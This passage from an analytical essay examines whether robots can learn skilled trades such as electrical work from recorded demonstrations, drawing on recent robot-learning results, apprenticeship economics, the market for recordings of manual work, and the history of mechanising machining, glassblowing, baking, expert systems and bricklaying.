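| Folding napkins for 24 hours without help | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |

CATL's robots come closest to an electrician's work because they handle flexible cables, which twist and sag as the robot moves them. But they work in a factory, with connectors made to plug in. Rivière and Denain chose a harder test: connecting the cables inside a desktop computer's case, where space is tight and the robot can see little. This task is a fair substitute for work in a crowded electrical panel, and no robot had attempted all of it. Rivière and Denain also describe a robot at Berkeley that holds the planks of a simple shelf in place while a person drives all the screws.

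In welding, a high success rate may be a poor measure of a robot's skill. Robot arms have long welded car bodies, but each repeats a programmed path on the same joint thousands of times, so it doesn't need a welder's experience with awkward joints. On building sites, Rivière and Denain found mostly specialised machines for single steps such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying. Sites keep changing, which makes them much harder for robots than warehouses.

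The clearest case of a robot learning a skilled manual procedure by imitation comes from surgery. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University trained a robot on recorded demonstrations of part of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts a duct and an artery. The robot then completed this part without human help on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. One network generated verbal instructions, including corrections when something went wrong, and another turned them into movements, so the system had a way to recover from errors. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a failure rate of about 30%, and the organs were outside the body, where they do not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. The experiment does show that robots can learn tasks much harder than laundry by imitation when experts already work through a machine that records their movements.

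### Does the skill transfer?

Rivière and Denain concluded in February that the main bottleneck was transfer to new objects and settings, and that few demonstrations tested it. They suspected that Physical Intelligence's robot had trained on the particular locks it was shown opening, because it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Laundry and tidying demonstrations were the exceptions. One of the company's models had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and an earlier model could clean up in entirely new homes, though the company admits that the earlier model did not always succeed on the first try.

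Later models have weakened that conclusion. Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task the company had collected no demonstrations of. Its staff searched the training data and found only two of their own recordings involving an air fryer, plus some from a public collection, all quite different from the test. The robot did part of the job from a one-line instruction, after some false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train the part of the system that plans the steps, after which the robot could do the task alone. The company had predicted in 2025 that robots would learn from such coaching.

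π0.7 also folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings. Experienced operators, who had folded laundry by remote control with a smaller robot, tried the same arms for the first time. They succeeded about as often as the model did, roughly 80% of the time. This is close to the test that would separate missing knowledge from poor hardware. Since skilled people did no better with the same arms, the model does not seem to have lacked much that they knew about folding. For folding shirts, at least, better or more familiar arms might now help more than further demonstrations.

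Robots still succeed less often at new tasks. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks it has trained on, but only 60 to 80% of the time at new tasks, or at familiar tasks on a new robot. If a repair involved five unfamiliar operations, each with a 70% chance of success, the robot would complete it about one time in six.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* calls the generalisation of rival models "largely superficial", because most tests change the appearance of a scene slightly and keep the same robot, task and layout. The team's own model did better than earlier ones under less familiar conditions and could recover from some errors. In April 2026, Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reported Stanford's finding that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That is a success rate of about 12%, compared with Physical Intelligence's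 52% on chores it had trained for, so any single figure for household robots depends heavily on which tasks are chosen and how much the robots have practised them.

Rivière and Denain's conclusion therefore needs updating for chores, where robots now show some transfer, but it still holds for the trades. None of these experiments put a robot in an occupied old house with an undiagnosed fault. Some simpler tests are becoming easier to run, because in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting other companies upload data and adapt its latest models to their own robots. An electrical contractor with a robot and a few hours of recorded panel work could now measure how often the robot succeeds on a panel it has never seen.

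## Whether tradespeople will pass on what they know

A contractor that wants to teach a robot to work on electrical panels needs an electrician willing to wear a camera on the job. That electrician may be training a replacement, which is a good reason to refuse. Yet tradespeople have long taught apprentices who might later take their customers. Economists have an explanation for why masters do this and why they take so long to do it.

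### Why masters teach slowly

In *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) consider a master whose apprentice has no money and may leave at any time. The master can't sell the training on credit, because the apprentice could leave without paying and the knowledge can't be repossessed. So the apprentice works in exchange for training, and the master always withholds enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile.

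An earlier version, Garicano and Rayo's *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), divides time into periods, but the algebra is simpler if time is continuous. Suppose a fully trained worker produces output worth 1 a year, and an apprentice with *t* years of training produces a fraction *x*(*t*) of that. The master keeps everything the apprentice produces until training ends in year *T*. Both discount the future at a rate *r*, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/*r* today.

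An apprentice who leaves after *t* years can earn *x*(*t*) a year for ever, which is worth *x*(*t*)/*r*. One who stays earns nothing until year *T* and 1 a year from then on, which is worth e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))/*r*. The apprentice therefore stays only if

*x*(*t*) ≤ e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

A more skilled apprentice produces more for the master, so the master teaches right up to this limit. The apprentice's output at time *t*, discounted back to the start, is e^(−*rt*) × e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)). This equals e^(−*rT*), whatever the value of *t*, so the master's profit over the whole training is

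*T* · e^(−*rT*)

A longer apprenticeship gives the master more years of unpaid work. But an apprentice with longer to wait will stay only if there is more still to learn, so the master has to start with less teaching and gets less output each year. Profit peaks where its slope, e^(−*rT*)(1 − *rT*), is zero, which is at *T* = 1/*r*. The apprentice then starts at e^(−1), or about 37% of full output, whatever the discount rate. At a rate of 10%, the best length for the master is ten years:

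| Length of training | Output at the start | Value to the master | Value to the apprentice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 61% | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 10 years | 37% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 years | 14% | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The values are in years of full output, discounted to the start. If the master taught everything on the first day, the total would be 10 instead of 7.4, but the apprentice would get all of it. Nothing in the model makes the trade hard to learn, so the apprenticeship lasts ten years only because the master needs to get paid.

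At a discount rate of 25%, the formula gives four years, about as long as an electrician's apprenticeship. That match proves little, because real apprentices need time to learn and also draw wages. Apprentices' menial work is somewhat better evidence. In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (2019), Fudenberg and Rayo extend the model and find that apprentices accept low wages and overwork in exchange for training. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that where there is a lot to learn, the early years should include a lot of menial work, and gave the example of kitchen staff who chop vegetables for months or years. An electrician's apprentice who spends the first year pulling cable and sweeping up fits the prediction, though a beginner can't safely do much else.

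The 2013 version also covers a trainee who becomes a rival. Suppose the master loses an amount equal to a share *k* of what the trainee produces, during and after the training. In continuous time, the best length of training for the master becomes 1/(*r*(1 − *k*)). At a discount rate of 10%, a master who loses 50 cents for every dollar the trainee earns should spread the teaching over twenty years, and one who loses nearly the whole dollar should hardly teach at all. On this reasoning, a master would seem to have the least incentive to teach a robot that could take over the entire trade.

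### A buyer with cash and many sellers

But the company that owns the robot might have enough money to buy all the master's knowledge at once. In the 2013 model, at a 10% discount rate, the master takes any payment of up to 3.7 years' output as an entrance fee and still teaches at the usual pace. An apprentice who can pay ten years' output, the full value of the knowledge, learns everything immediately, but hardly any apprentice has that much.

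The robot company probably won't have to pay that much, because it doesn't need any particular electrician. When masters compete for apprentices in Garicano and Rayo's model, one possible outcome is that every master teaches everything immediately for free. Other outcomes are better for the masters, and each master in the model has only one apprentice. The company is in a stronger position than those apprentices because it can copy what it learns from a few electricians to every robot it makes.

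Some invented but plausible prices show how lopsided the bargain is. Suppose a company wants 10,000 hours of recordings in each of 100 trades and pays tradespeople $50 for each hour, on top of their usual earnings. The bill is

100 × 10,000 × $50 = $50 million

Now suppose the company instead had to compensate 800,000 electricians for losing $20,000 a year each once robots arrived:

800,000 × $20,000 = $16 billion a year

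The electricians' share of the recording bill is $500,000. Even if robots needed a thousand times as many hours of recordings, that share would be $500 million, or about 3% of one year's compensation.

An electrician who gets such an offer has little reason to refuse. Suppose the company offers $10,000 for 200 hours and needs fifty sellers, and the robots would then cost each electrician $20,000 a year. If one electrician refuses and the company takes a week to find another, the refusal delays that loss by a week, which saves the electrician about $385. If every electrician refused and that delayed the robots by a year, each would keep $20,000, twice the fee. All of them would gain from a general refusal, but each would gain more by selling while the others refused.

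Almost everyone would also have to refuse. If 99% of electricians turned the company down, the remaining 8,000 could supply 10,000 hours by recording for 75 minutes each. Withholding knowledge can therefore delay automation only if the people who hold it act together.

This arithmetic applies to skills that most of the trade shares. If only five technicians in the country understood a certain lift controller, each refusal to share that knowledge would matter, and the five could easily agree on a price. Robot companies might go years without the knowledge, though they could skip that controller and still sell robots for nearly everything else.

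Paying for an electrician's time also doesn't guarantee the electrician's best work. Someone who earns $50 an hour for recordings has a reason to work slowly. A company could instead pay by the job and record many electricians on similar jobs. If most took a morning and one took twenty minutes, the company could train its robots mainly on the fastest electrician's recordings without knowing what trick made the work faster. An electrician who knew the trick could still hide it by working as slowly as everyone else, but would then spend a morning on a twenty-minute job.

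### Guild secrecy and its leaks

Craft guilds controlled many trades in European towns before the nineteenth century and were a long-lasting attempt by craftsmen to act together. Historians disagree about their purpose. In *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), S. R. Epstein argued that guilds mainly made apprenticeship workable, and that journeymen travelling for work spread techniques from town to town. Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *The European Guilds* (2019), sees them mostly as cartels that enriched members at other people's expense.

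Wallis (2006), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds*, agrees with Ogilvie about the guilds' motive, arguing that they regulated apprenticeship primarily to limit numbers and reduce competition. Wallis also notes that apprentices often quit, and argues that neither they nor their masters risked losing much when a contract broke down. This is roughly what Garicano and Rayo's model predicts. Their apprentice is always only just willing to stay, so a slightly better offer elsewhere would end the arrangement.

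Tradespeople can limit the number of apprentices more easily than they can keep secrets from them, because an apprentice watches them work all day. Naked Capitalism's *Apprenticeship and the Rise of Europe*, a reprinted column by David de la Croix and colleagues, describes apprentices who spent most of their waking hours in the workshop and learned, often by imitation, from journeymen and older apprentices as well as from the master. In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (2018), de la Croix, Matthias Doepke and Joel Mokyr credit guilds and travelling journeymen with part of Europe's economic lead, because they let young people learn from masters outside their families.

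Some places did try hard to keep secrets. Karel Davids found in *Craft Secrecy in Europe in the Early Modern Period* (2005) that secrecy varied from place to place. Venice, the famous case, forbade its glassmakers on the island of Murano to take their skills abroad. Some went anyway, and by the late sixteenth century emigrants were making Venetian-style glass in Antwerp and London.

The Venetians perfected their clear glass in the middle of the fifteenth century, and the secret took around a century to leak. This precedent suggests that tradespeople could also withhold what they know for a long time, but their situation differs in two ways. First, Venice had its glassmakers on one island and could threaten their families, whereas nobody has comparable power over 800,000 electricians. Second, a foreign ruler who lured a glassmaker away got one workshop, which had to train its own apprentices,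 while a company that records an electrician can use the recording everywhere.

Modern electricians have something like a guild in their licensing boards and unions. A licensing board can stop an unlicensed person, and presumably an unlicensed robot, from wiring a house. This legal barrier restricts use of the knowledge but does little to stop a licensed electrician from selling a recording.

### Hiding and sharing at work

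People also keep knowledge from colleagues without a guild to organise them. Catherine Connelly and colleagues, in *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (2012), studied how workers respond when a colleague asks for knowledge they would rather not share. Some pretend not to know, some give a partial answer and promise the rest later, and others say they aren't allowed to tell. Workers were more likely to hide knowledge from people they distrusted.

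An electrician could use any of these methods on an interviewer from a robot company, and would probably distrust the interviewer too. The methods work less well against a camera that runs for months, because hiding a shortcut would mean working more slowly for all that time.

Xerox's copier technicians are the best-known example of workers who shared freely. In the 1990s the company built a system called Eureka, in which technicians wrote up fixes that the manuals had missed. Other technicians checked each tip before it went to everyone, with the author's name on it. Daniel Bobrow and Jack Whalen, who worked on the system, recall in *Community Knowledge Sharing in Practice* (2002) that its designers decided against paying for tips, partly because they feared getting a lot of poor ones. By a widely repeated estimate, Eureka saved Xerox around $100 million.

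Xerox's technicians shared their unwritten tips for little more than recognition once Eureka made it easy. But they all worked for one company, so a technician didn't lose customers by helping a colleague. Electricians in the same town are rivals, which may be why they share unusual faults online mostly with strangers. Xerox's technicians also didn't have to worry that their tips would train a machine to replace them. So although Eureka is good evidence that tradespeople enjoy passing on what they know, it is weak evidence that they will keep doing so when a robot company asks.

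### What companies pay for recordings

By the autumn of 2026 several companies were buying recordings of manual work, and at least one wanted recordings of the skilled trades in particular. HUMXN (2026), which collects data for training robots, announced in October that it would pay for plumbing, electrical, heating and some cleaning jobs in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami. Householders get the work free if they let somebody with wearable recording equipment into their homes. HUMXN argues that skilled people don't move naturally in a laboratory. It wants recordings of the whole job, including how workers inspect the site, test the system, cope with surprises and decide whether the result is good enough. If the scheme grows, it could supply much of what the existing collections lack, including recordings of work in old houses and on unstaged faults.

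Under the scheme, the householder receives a free repair. HUMXN makes its arrangements with home-service companies, and the technicians receive their normal pay, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI公司HUMXN免费上门修水电、通管道，只为录像收集数据训练AI机器人* (2026). HUMXN's founder, Thomas Unise, says that the people who create the value should share in the proceeds. On the reported terms, though, the technicians get no extra pay for being recorded.

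Recording this way costs more than $50 an hour. If a visit costs $200 an hour, 10,000 hours of electrical work would cost $2 million, which is four times the earlier figure but still trivial compared with $16 billion a year. The price might have to rise if technicians started to object, but it could rise a lot before it deterred anyone.

Other buyers go directly to workers. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app that usually supplies line cooks and now pays people to wear a camera. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to record jobs such as preparing food, stocking shelves and repairing equipment. The company says it gathered over a million hours of recordings in a month. At $50 an hour, that would have cost over $50 million. The company has raised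 only $16 million from investors, so either its customers are covering the cost or it pays workers much less. Many people evidently accept these offers, but it is unclear how many are qualified tradespeople, and recording work such as stocking shelves doesn't put anyone's trade licence at risk.

Some workers have no real choice. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) follows Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. She was wearing a camera for the third time when NPR's reporter told her that the footage was for training robots. She earns $90 a month, or under 40 cents an hour, for a six-day week. Some other Indian workers sign up to be recorded because it pays by the hour. Astha Kapoor, whose institute studies how technology affects people, calls it exploitation to record workers without explaining why.

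An electrician is harder to pressure into wearing a camera than a packer earning $90 a month, because many electricians work for themselves and others could quickly find a new employer. A large repair firm could still make the camera a condition of employment, perhaps to settle customers' complaints, and sell the footage later. Customers may be harder to persuade than staff. Shao notes that cameras worn at work can also record co-workers and passers-by. An electrician's camera records the inside of the customer's home, and HUMXN's free repairs partly compensate customers for that.

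A shortage of electricians could make them more willing to cooperate. Ravi Shankar, who runs a company in Karur that sells this kind of film, told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees and dusting solar panels in remote places. He expects robots to cost more than Indian labour. Where electricians have more work than they can handle, the first robots would take jobs that nobody was free to do, and an electrician might see little harm in helping to train them. That would change if the robots became cheap, but the company would already have the recordings by then.

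### Unions, courts and copied skills

Workers who can stop production are better placed to act together. In June 2026, the union at Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, prepared to use a strike to win job protection against Atlas, a humanoid robot that Hyundai plans to put in its factories (Lee Min-hyung, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). The union struck for 60 hours over the year, including its first full-day strike in ten years. IANS's *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement* (2026) puts the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won, about $1.7 billion. Hyundai's own estimate, reported in Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026), is more than 1 trillion won.

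The union and the company reached a tentative deal in August that included a pay rise and bonuses. Its terms on robots were mild and fell far short of a veto. According to the company, both sides agreed that robotics was essential to Hyundai's survival, and promised to share information about new projects and respond jointly to changes in the industry. The union was one of the best placed in the world for this kind of fight, but it used its strength mainly to win higher pay and bonuses.

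The dispute was also about where Hyundai may use robots, which is a separate matter from who may record the workers. A strike at Hyundai stops production at the company that wants the robots. If electricians went on strike, it would hurt their customers, but a robot company could still buy recordings from those who kept working or from electricians in another country. Unions might do better to bargain over the price of recordings, for example by demanding a royalty on every robot trained on their members' work. This would make the robots slightly more expensive but would not delay their use much.

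Office workers face the same problem more acutely, because their work leaves a record whether they cooperate or not. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) describes colleague.skill, a program that a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai released in the spring. It can use a team's messages and documents from workplace apps to write weekly reports, carry out routine procedures and review code. The researcher wanted to preserve what his team knew, and nearly 15,000 people marked the project as a favourite within days. Their colleagues might understandably resist, since anyone whose know-how sits in old messages may have given it away before being asked. Electricians are better protected, because a film crew or helmet camera is easy to notice, and a repair firm's invoices and job notes contain little of what its staff know.

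Chinese courts have made this kind of copying less risky for the workers being copied. According to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), one judge ruled that employers can't shift the risks of normal technological change onto employees, and added that companies should offer other posts or training before ending a contract. Courts in other major cities have ruled similarly. Job protection, which people usually expect to slow automation, could also speed up the collection of knowledge, because employees who will keep a job either way lose less by teaching the machine. Rulings like these don't protect self-employed electricians.

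### Retirement

Some knowledge will disappear before anyone offers to buy it. If electricians work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, about 20,000 of 800,000 retire every year. At that rate, everyone who now has more than thirty years' experience would stop work within ten years. These electricians are the most likely to have seen a fault that turns up once in a decade, or to remember how people wired houses in the 1980s.

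Retirement also removes the main reason for withholding knowledge. An electrician in the last month of work has no customers to lose to a rival, and in the apprenticeship model *k* falls to zero. A company could collect 10,000 hours by paying one year's retirees for half an hour each. It could ask them to describe their strangest jobs, or to watch footage from a trainee's camera and say where they would look next. These conversations would yield unwritten knowledge and old trade secrets, but not the feel of a loose screw. If the law changes, the Hyundai deal would raise the retirement age from 60 to 65, leaving five more years to record the company's oldest workers.

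Most retiring electricians have already passed on much of what they know, because apprentices worked beside them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) treats a novice's work as both a source of output and a way to learn what the expert knows. If machines take over pulling cable and wiring new panels, firms will have less reason to hire apprentices, and more of the knowledge needed for difficult repairs will be lost when electricians retire. A company that automated the easy half of the trade and waited ten years to start on the rest might find fewer experts left to learn from.

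Even so, lost knowledge doesn't always hold robots back, because a robot only has to match the electricians who are still working. If nobody alive can repair a certain 1960s controller, the owner will have to replace it with or without robots. The loss matters more when equipment outlasts the people who understand it and costs too much to replace, as is often true of the wiring inside the walls of an old house.

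## How earlier crafts were mechanised

Some machines have copied a craftsman's techniques, as Vernon expects robots to do, but those that took over most of a craft's work usually did it differently, as Binder would expect. For each case, it helps to know what the craftsman knew, how the machine's makers obtained that knowledge or managed without it, and how many years passed between the first working machine and general use. The number of years is approximate because machines spread gradually and few people counted the machines in use.

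### Taylor's experiments on cutting metal

A machinist turning a steel shaft on a lathe in 1880 decided from experience how fast to spin the metal and how far to advance the tool with each turn. Frederick Taylor, an engineer at a Philadelphia steelworks, began testing these decisions by experiment and continued for 26 years. He found that the best choices depended on twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, puts the total at 30,000 to 50,000 recorded experiments, which cut more than 800,000 pounds of steel and iron into chips.

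Taylor's group could not have got these results by interviewing machinists, because some of the results contradicted what the trade believed. Manufacturers of one kind of tool steel warned customers never to put water on it, but the group found that a heavy stream of water let tools made from it cut about a third faster. Between 1898 and 1900 the group heated chromium-tungsten tools nearly to melting point, which the trade believed would ruin them, and the treated tools did two to four times as much work as before.

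The formulas were too complicated to use at a lathe. Mathematicians offered little encouragement, and four or five people, at various times over fifteen years, spent nearly all their working hours looking for a quick way to solve them. The resulting slide rule, developed at Bethlehem Steel around 1900, codified knowledge that no machinist had possessed and let an ordinary workman find the right speed and feed.

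Taylor describes a contest with a machinist who had been making the same parts for ten years or more. Someone who had never seen the work before, using a slide rule, made them two and a half to nine times as fast. Both sides used the new steel, so it can't explain the difference. But Taylor's people had also changed the machine's pulleys and reground the tools, so the slide rule explains only part of the gain. Taylor also had an interest in the result, because he was promoting a system of management.

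These experiments are a precedent for Sutton's argument that a machine should discover things for itself. Getting from the first trials to a usable slide rule took about twenty years, partly because each trial used up metal. A robot practising in simulation would use up no metal, but nobody could have written a good simulator of metal cutting before doing the experiments. Taylor codified only two of a machinist's decisions, and factories still needed machinists to set up the work and run the lathes.

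### Copying the machinist or writing numbers

After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to make a machine tool run automatically. The first, record-playback, copied a machinist's work. Noble's history *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) describes how Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee of General Electric (GE) demonstrated it in Schenectady, New York, in 1947. Somebody made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the tool's movements. The tape then made the machine repeat them to within a thousandth of an inch.

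A tape of this kind is what robot companies call a demonstration, but the machine could only replay it. If the next piece of metal was harder, or the tool had worn down, the same movements produced a worse part. Noble thinks the engineers underestimated this problem. Imitation learning is an attempt to solve it.

In the second method, numerical control, a programmer worked from the drawing instead of a recording, imagined each cut, and wrote the positions and speeds as numbers on a tape. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), funded by the US Air Force, demonstrated it in 1952. Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, for which someone worked out the pattern on squared paper and punched it into cards.

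Numerical control won out over record-playback, and Noble argues that managers preferred it because it took control of the work away from machinists. GE's workers in Schenectady had won a bitter strike in 1946, and the company wanted its authority back. Noble's interviewees remembered a visitor saying of record-playback, "Do what I say, not what I do." Earl Troup of GE explained that a machinist who made the tape would still decide the speeds, the number of cuts and the output. Bethlehem Steel had already complained to GE about operators who limited how many steel rolls they finished a day. In Britain, a trade-union consultant found in 1968 that machinists had kept control of automatic machines only where they programmed them by record-playback or another manual method.

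The visitor's remark also had a technical meaning, which is the main reply to Noble. Record-playback could reproduce only what a machinist could already do. The Air Force was beginning to want aircraft parts that required a cutter to move along five axes at once, a motion nobody can steer by hand. Noble answers that machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking, and that engineers could have edited the pauses out of the tape and replayed it faster.

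Noble's own evidence also suggests more mundane explanations. GE's system was unfinished, had about two hundred electronic tubes, and added errors during both recording and playback. GE offered it only to machine tool manufacturers, who had little wish to make their own designs obsolete, and never directly to the workshops that might have wanted it.

The later spread of numerical control is hard to explain by managers' wish for control alone. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who headed a company in the business, objected that most of these machines were in small workshops, over half of which had fewer than ten employees. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with survey figures from 1983. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines, which refutes Kuttner's claim, but they also had 60% of all machine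 tools. Smaller plants had therefore adopted numerical control in proportion to their share of machine tools, even though their owners could supervise the machinists in person.

Kuttner added that he had never seen the changeover to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The machinist no longer steered the tool but still had to work out how to remove the metal. At least in small workshops, numerical control replaced the machinist's tacit manual knowledge before it replaced the planning.

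Numerical control took more than thirty years to reach general use. According to the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop, a few numerically controlled machines appeared at the 1955 machine tool show, and by 1960 they were a main attraction. In 1982 they made up 41% by value of new metal-cutting machines produced in the leading industrial countries, but a few years later they were still only about 5% of the metal-cutting machines in American factories. The 5% share understates their importance, since one could do the work of several older machines. Factories keep machine tools for decades, so a better machine spreads slowly even when no knowledge is missing.

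Missing knowledge certainly did not hold back record-playback. By 1947 GE could record a machinist's movements on tape for little more than the price of the tape. It didn't need the machinists' cooperation, because its engineers did the machining for the recordings themselves and never told the union about the project. Manufacturers of industrial robots later adopted the method, and for decades people programmed robots by leading them through a movement.

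Kuttner thought numerical control suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Larger batches could justify the cost of a special machine, while skilled handwork was still profitable for smaller ones. Cheaper computers have since made small batches much easier to automate, but the same reasoning applies to repairing electrical faults in old houses, where almost every job is a batch of one.

### Bottles and bread

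To make a bottle by hand, a worker dipped an iron pipe into a furnace and turned it until the right weight of molten glass clung to the end. A blower then inflated the glass, usually inside a mould, and a third worker finished the neck. Much of the knowledge this work required was tacit. For example, a beginner had to learn by practice how much glass to collect, because too little made the walls thin.

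Michael Owens knew how to blow glass by hand, having started work in a glassworks at ten and become a blower by fifteen. But the bottle machine he brought into commercial use in Toledo, Ohio, in 1903 used hardly any of that knowledge. A pump sucked glass up into a mould, a blade cut it off, and compressed air blew it into its final shape in a second mould. The size of the first mould fixed the amount of glass, so nobody had to judge it. Drawing from the same spot every time would have left a patch of chilled glass. A worker avoids this by dipping somewhere else, but Owens put the glass in a slowly turning pot, which moved the chilled patch away before the next draw.

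By about 1917 Owens machines made roughly half of American bottles, and by the late 1920s little handwork was left. Some of the delay arose because Owens's company licensed the machine for particular kinds of bottle instead of selling it to anyone who wanted one. Owens, a former glassblower, understood the task well enough to see which judgements a machine could do without, so it made no difference whether other glassblowers would have shared their skill. People still shape laboratory glassware by hand, partly because a chemist may want only one piece of a given design.

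Matsushita, the Japanese company now called Panasonic, tried to copy a baker's technique in its home bread machine, as Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi describe in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). Early versions burned the crust and left the middle raw. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described the movement to the engineers, who spent about a year adjusting the machine and added ribs inside it to hold the dough as the paddle turned. The machine went on sale in 1987 and was a great success.

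Nonaka and Takeuchi conclude that the baker's tacit knowledge had been made explicit in the machine and its manual. The story is important to Nonaka's theory. Gourlay, who reviewed the evidence for that theory, notes that the story is the theory's illustration of how people acquire know-how from one another.

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, compared making bread with and without a machine. They distinguish actions that people try to do the same way every time, which a machine can mimic, from actions that people vary to suit the situation, drawing on what their society expects. They found the machine mimicked only a few of the baker's actions. Its owner still has to buy suitable flour, measure it, and accept a loaf with a hole in the bottom where the paddle was.

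The objection convincingly explains where the baker's knowledge went, but it matters less to a forecaster. Customers wanted an acceptable loaf without much effort, and a twist and some ribs were enough to produce one. The case shows that an engineer who works beside a craftsman can sometimes find the one feature that matters much faster than anyone could codify the whole craft. But the mechanisation of commercial baking didn't depend on that discovery. Commercial bakeries had used mechanical mixers since the nineteenth century. From 1961 British bakers adopted the Chorleywood process, which replaces hours of fermentation with a few minutes of intense mixing, and most of Britain's bread came to be made by this method, which no hand baker could have demonstrated.

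### Interviewing the experts

The expert systems that Collins recalls from the 1980s stored specialists' interview answers as "if this, then that" rules. The Campbell Soup Company and Texas Instruments built one for the tall cookers that sterilise canned food. According to Oravec's *Canning Knowledge*, Aldo Cimino, one of the specialists, was retiring after 44 years, and Campbell reportedly planned to replace him with the program instead of training apprentices.

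Oravec says the program gauged how long to cook the soup, but the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, the wall text of a 1985–86 exhibit, describes it as a way to diagnose broken cookers. A rule quoted there supports the museum's description: if the temperature at a certain cooling spray is wrong, the air signals to its controller are correct, and the valve is not open, then the valve is faulty.

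A rule like this records unwritten knowledge well. A mechanic can learn from it what to check and what the result means, and needs no special feel to see whether a valve is open. Interviews suited Campbell because the company had one kind of machine, a specialist who would soon have no reason to withhold anything, and a clear use for the answers.

GE built a larger program for diesel-electric locomotives. Piero Bonissone and Harold Johnson of GE describe it in a paper in *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, the Denver Research Institute's proceedings of a 1983 workshop. The program had about 530 rules. Some 330 were for finding faults, and the rest supplied help such as drawings and repair videos. It started from the crew's complaint, listed possible faults and tried to prove each one, prompting the mechanic for a measurement when it needed one. GE sent a prototype into the field in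 July 1983. Bonissone and Johnson describe the rules as "partially representing" what one senior engineer knew, and they planned to expand them to about 1,200.

By 1999 GE had moved to another method, and *ICARUS* (Varma, 1999) gives the reasons. Accurate rules existed for only a small percentage of the ways a locomotive could fail. Engineers kept changing the locomotives, so the rules were hard to keep up to date. The experts had little time, and GE suspected that its fault records contained patterns that none of them knew about.

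The new program therefore learned from old repairs. Locomotives already logged their own faults, and GE had a record of what its mechanics had fixed. Varma's software matched the two for more than 200 locomotives and collected about 500 cases. An engineer only had to reject cases in which the fault messages were obviously unrelated to the repair. In about 80% of tests, the correct repair was among the program's first three suggestions. That figure overstates how well the program worked, because it leaves out repairs with few examples and those that the fault messages could not predict. The program also covered just over 50 of about 700 possible repairs.

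The change saved experts' time but depended on fault logs, which old houses don't keep. AI-directed work could create a similar record.

Rules also caused trouble outside the situations they were written for. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, warned that the rules of many such programs captured tactics for one narrow task, often without stating their limits. The mechanic using the program could not ask why a rule existed, as an apprentice can, and so might not see when to ignore it. The Los Angeles Times' *A Chance to Try Artificial Intelligence at Home* reported in 1986 that the basic software cost only $950, but that participants at a Texas Instruments symposium learned that the hard parts were getting the knowledge and persuading people to use it.

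Interviews sometimes worked. *Process Diagnosis System (PDS)* recounts the thirty-year history of a program that began when the researcher Mark Fox interviewed specialists in power-plant equipment at Westinghouse. The specialists could predict breakdowns from small changes in sensor readings, well before an alarm went off. The program was worth keeping up to date because power plants change slowly, have many sensors and lose a great deal of money when they stop, but few of these conditions hold for household wiring.

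### A century of bricklaying machines

Bricklaying suggests that recording a craft does not always lead quickly to its automation. Frank Gilbreth, later a pioneer of motion study, became an apprentice bricklayer in 1885. He noticed that the men teaching him used one set of movements when working fast, another when working slowly and a third when showing a beginner what to do. A tradesperson who demonstrates a task for a robot company may also use the movements they would use to teach a beginner.

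Gilbreth worked out which movements bricklaying required and published his system in 1909. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor reports that Gilbreth cut the movements per brick from eighteen to five, and that his trained men laid 350 bricks an hour on a job where 120 had been normal. Much of the gain came from redesigning the task. Gilbreth's adjustable scaffold kept the bricks at a convenient height, labourers stacked them with the best side outwards, and the mortar was soft enough for the bricklayer to press each brick into place without tapping it. Taylor doesn't separate the effects of the new movements, the new equipment and Gilbreth's choice of men.

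By then inventors were patenting bricklaying machines. A British newsreel from 1967 shows one, the Motor Mason, laying a straight wall as it moves along a track. German researchers built robot prototypes in the 1990s. None of these machines came into general use.

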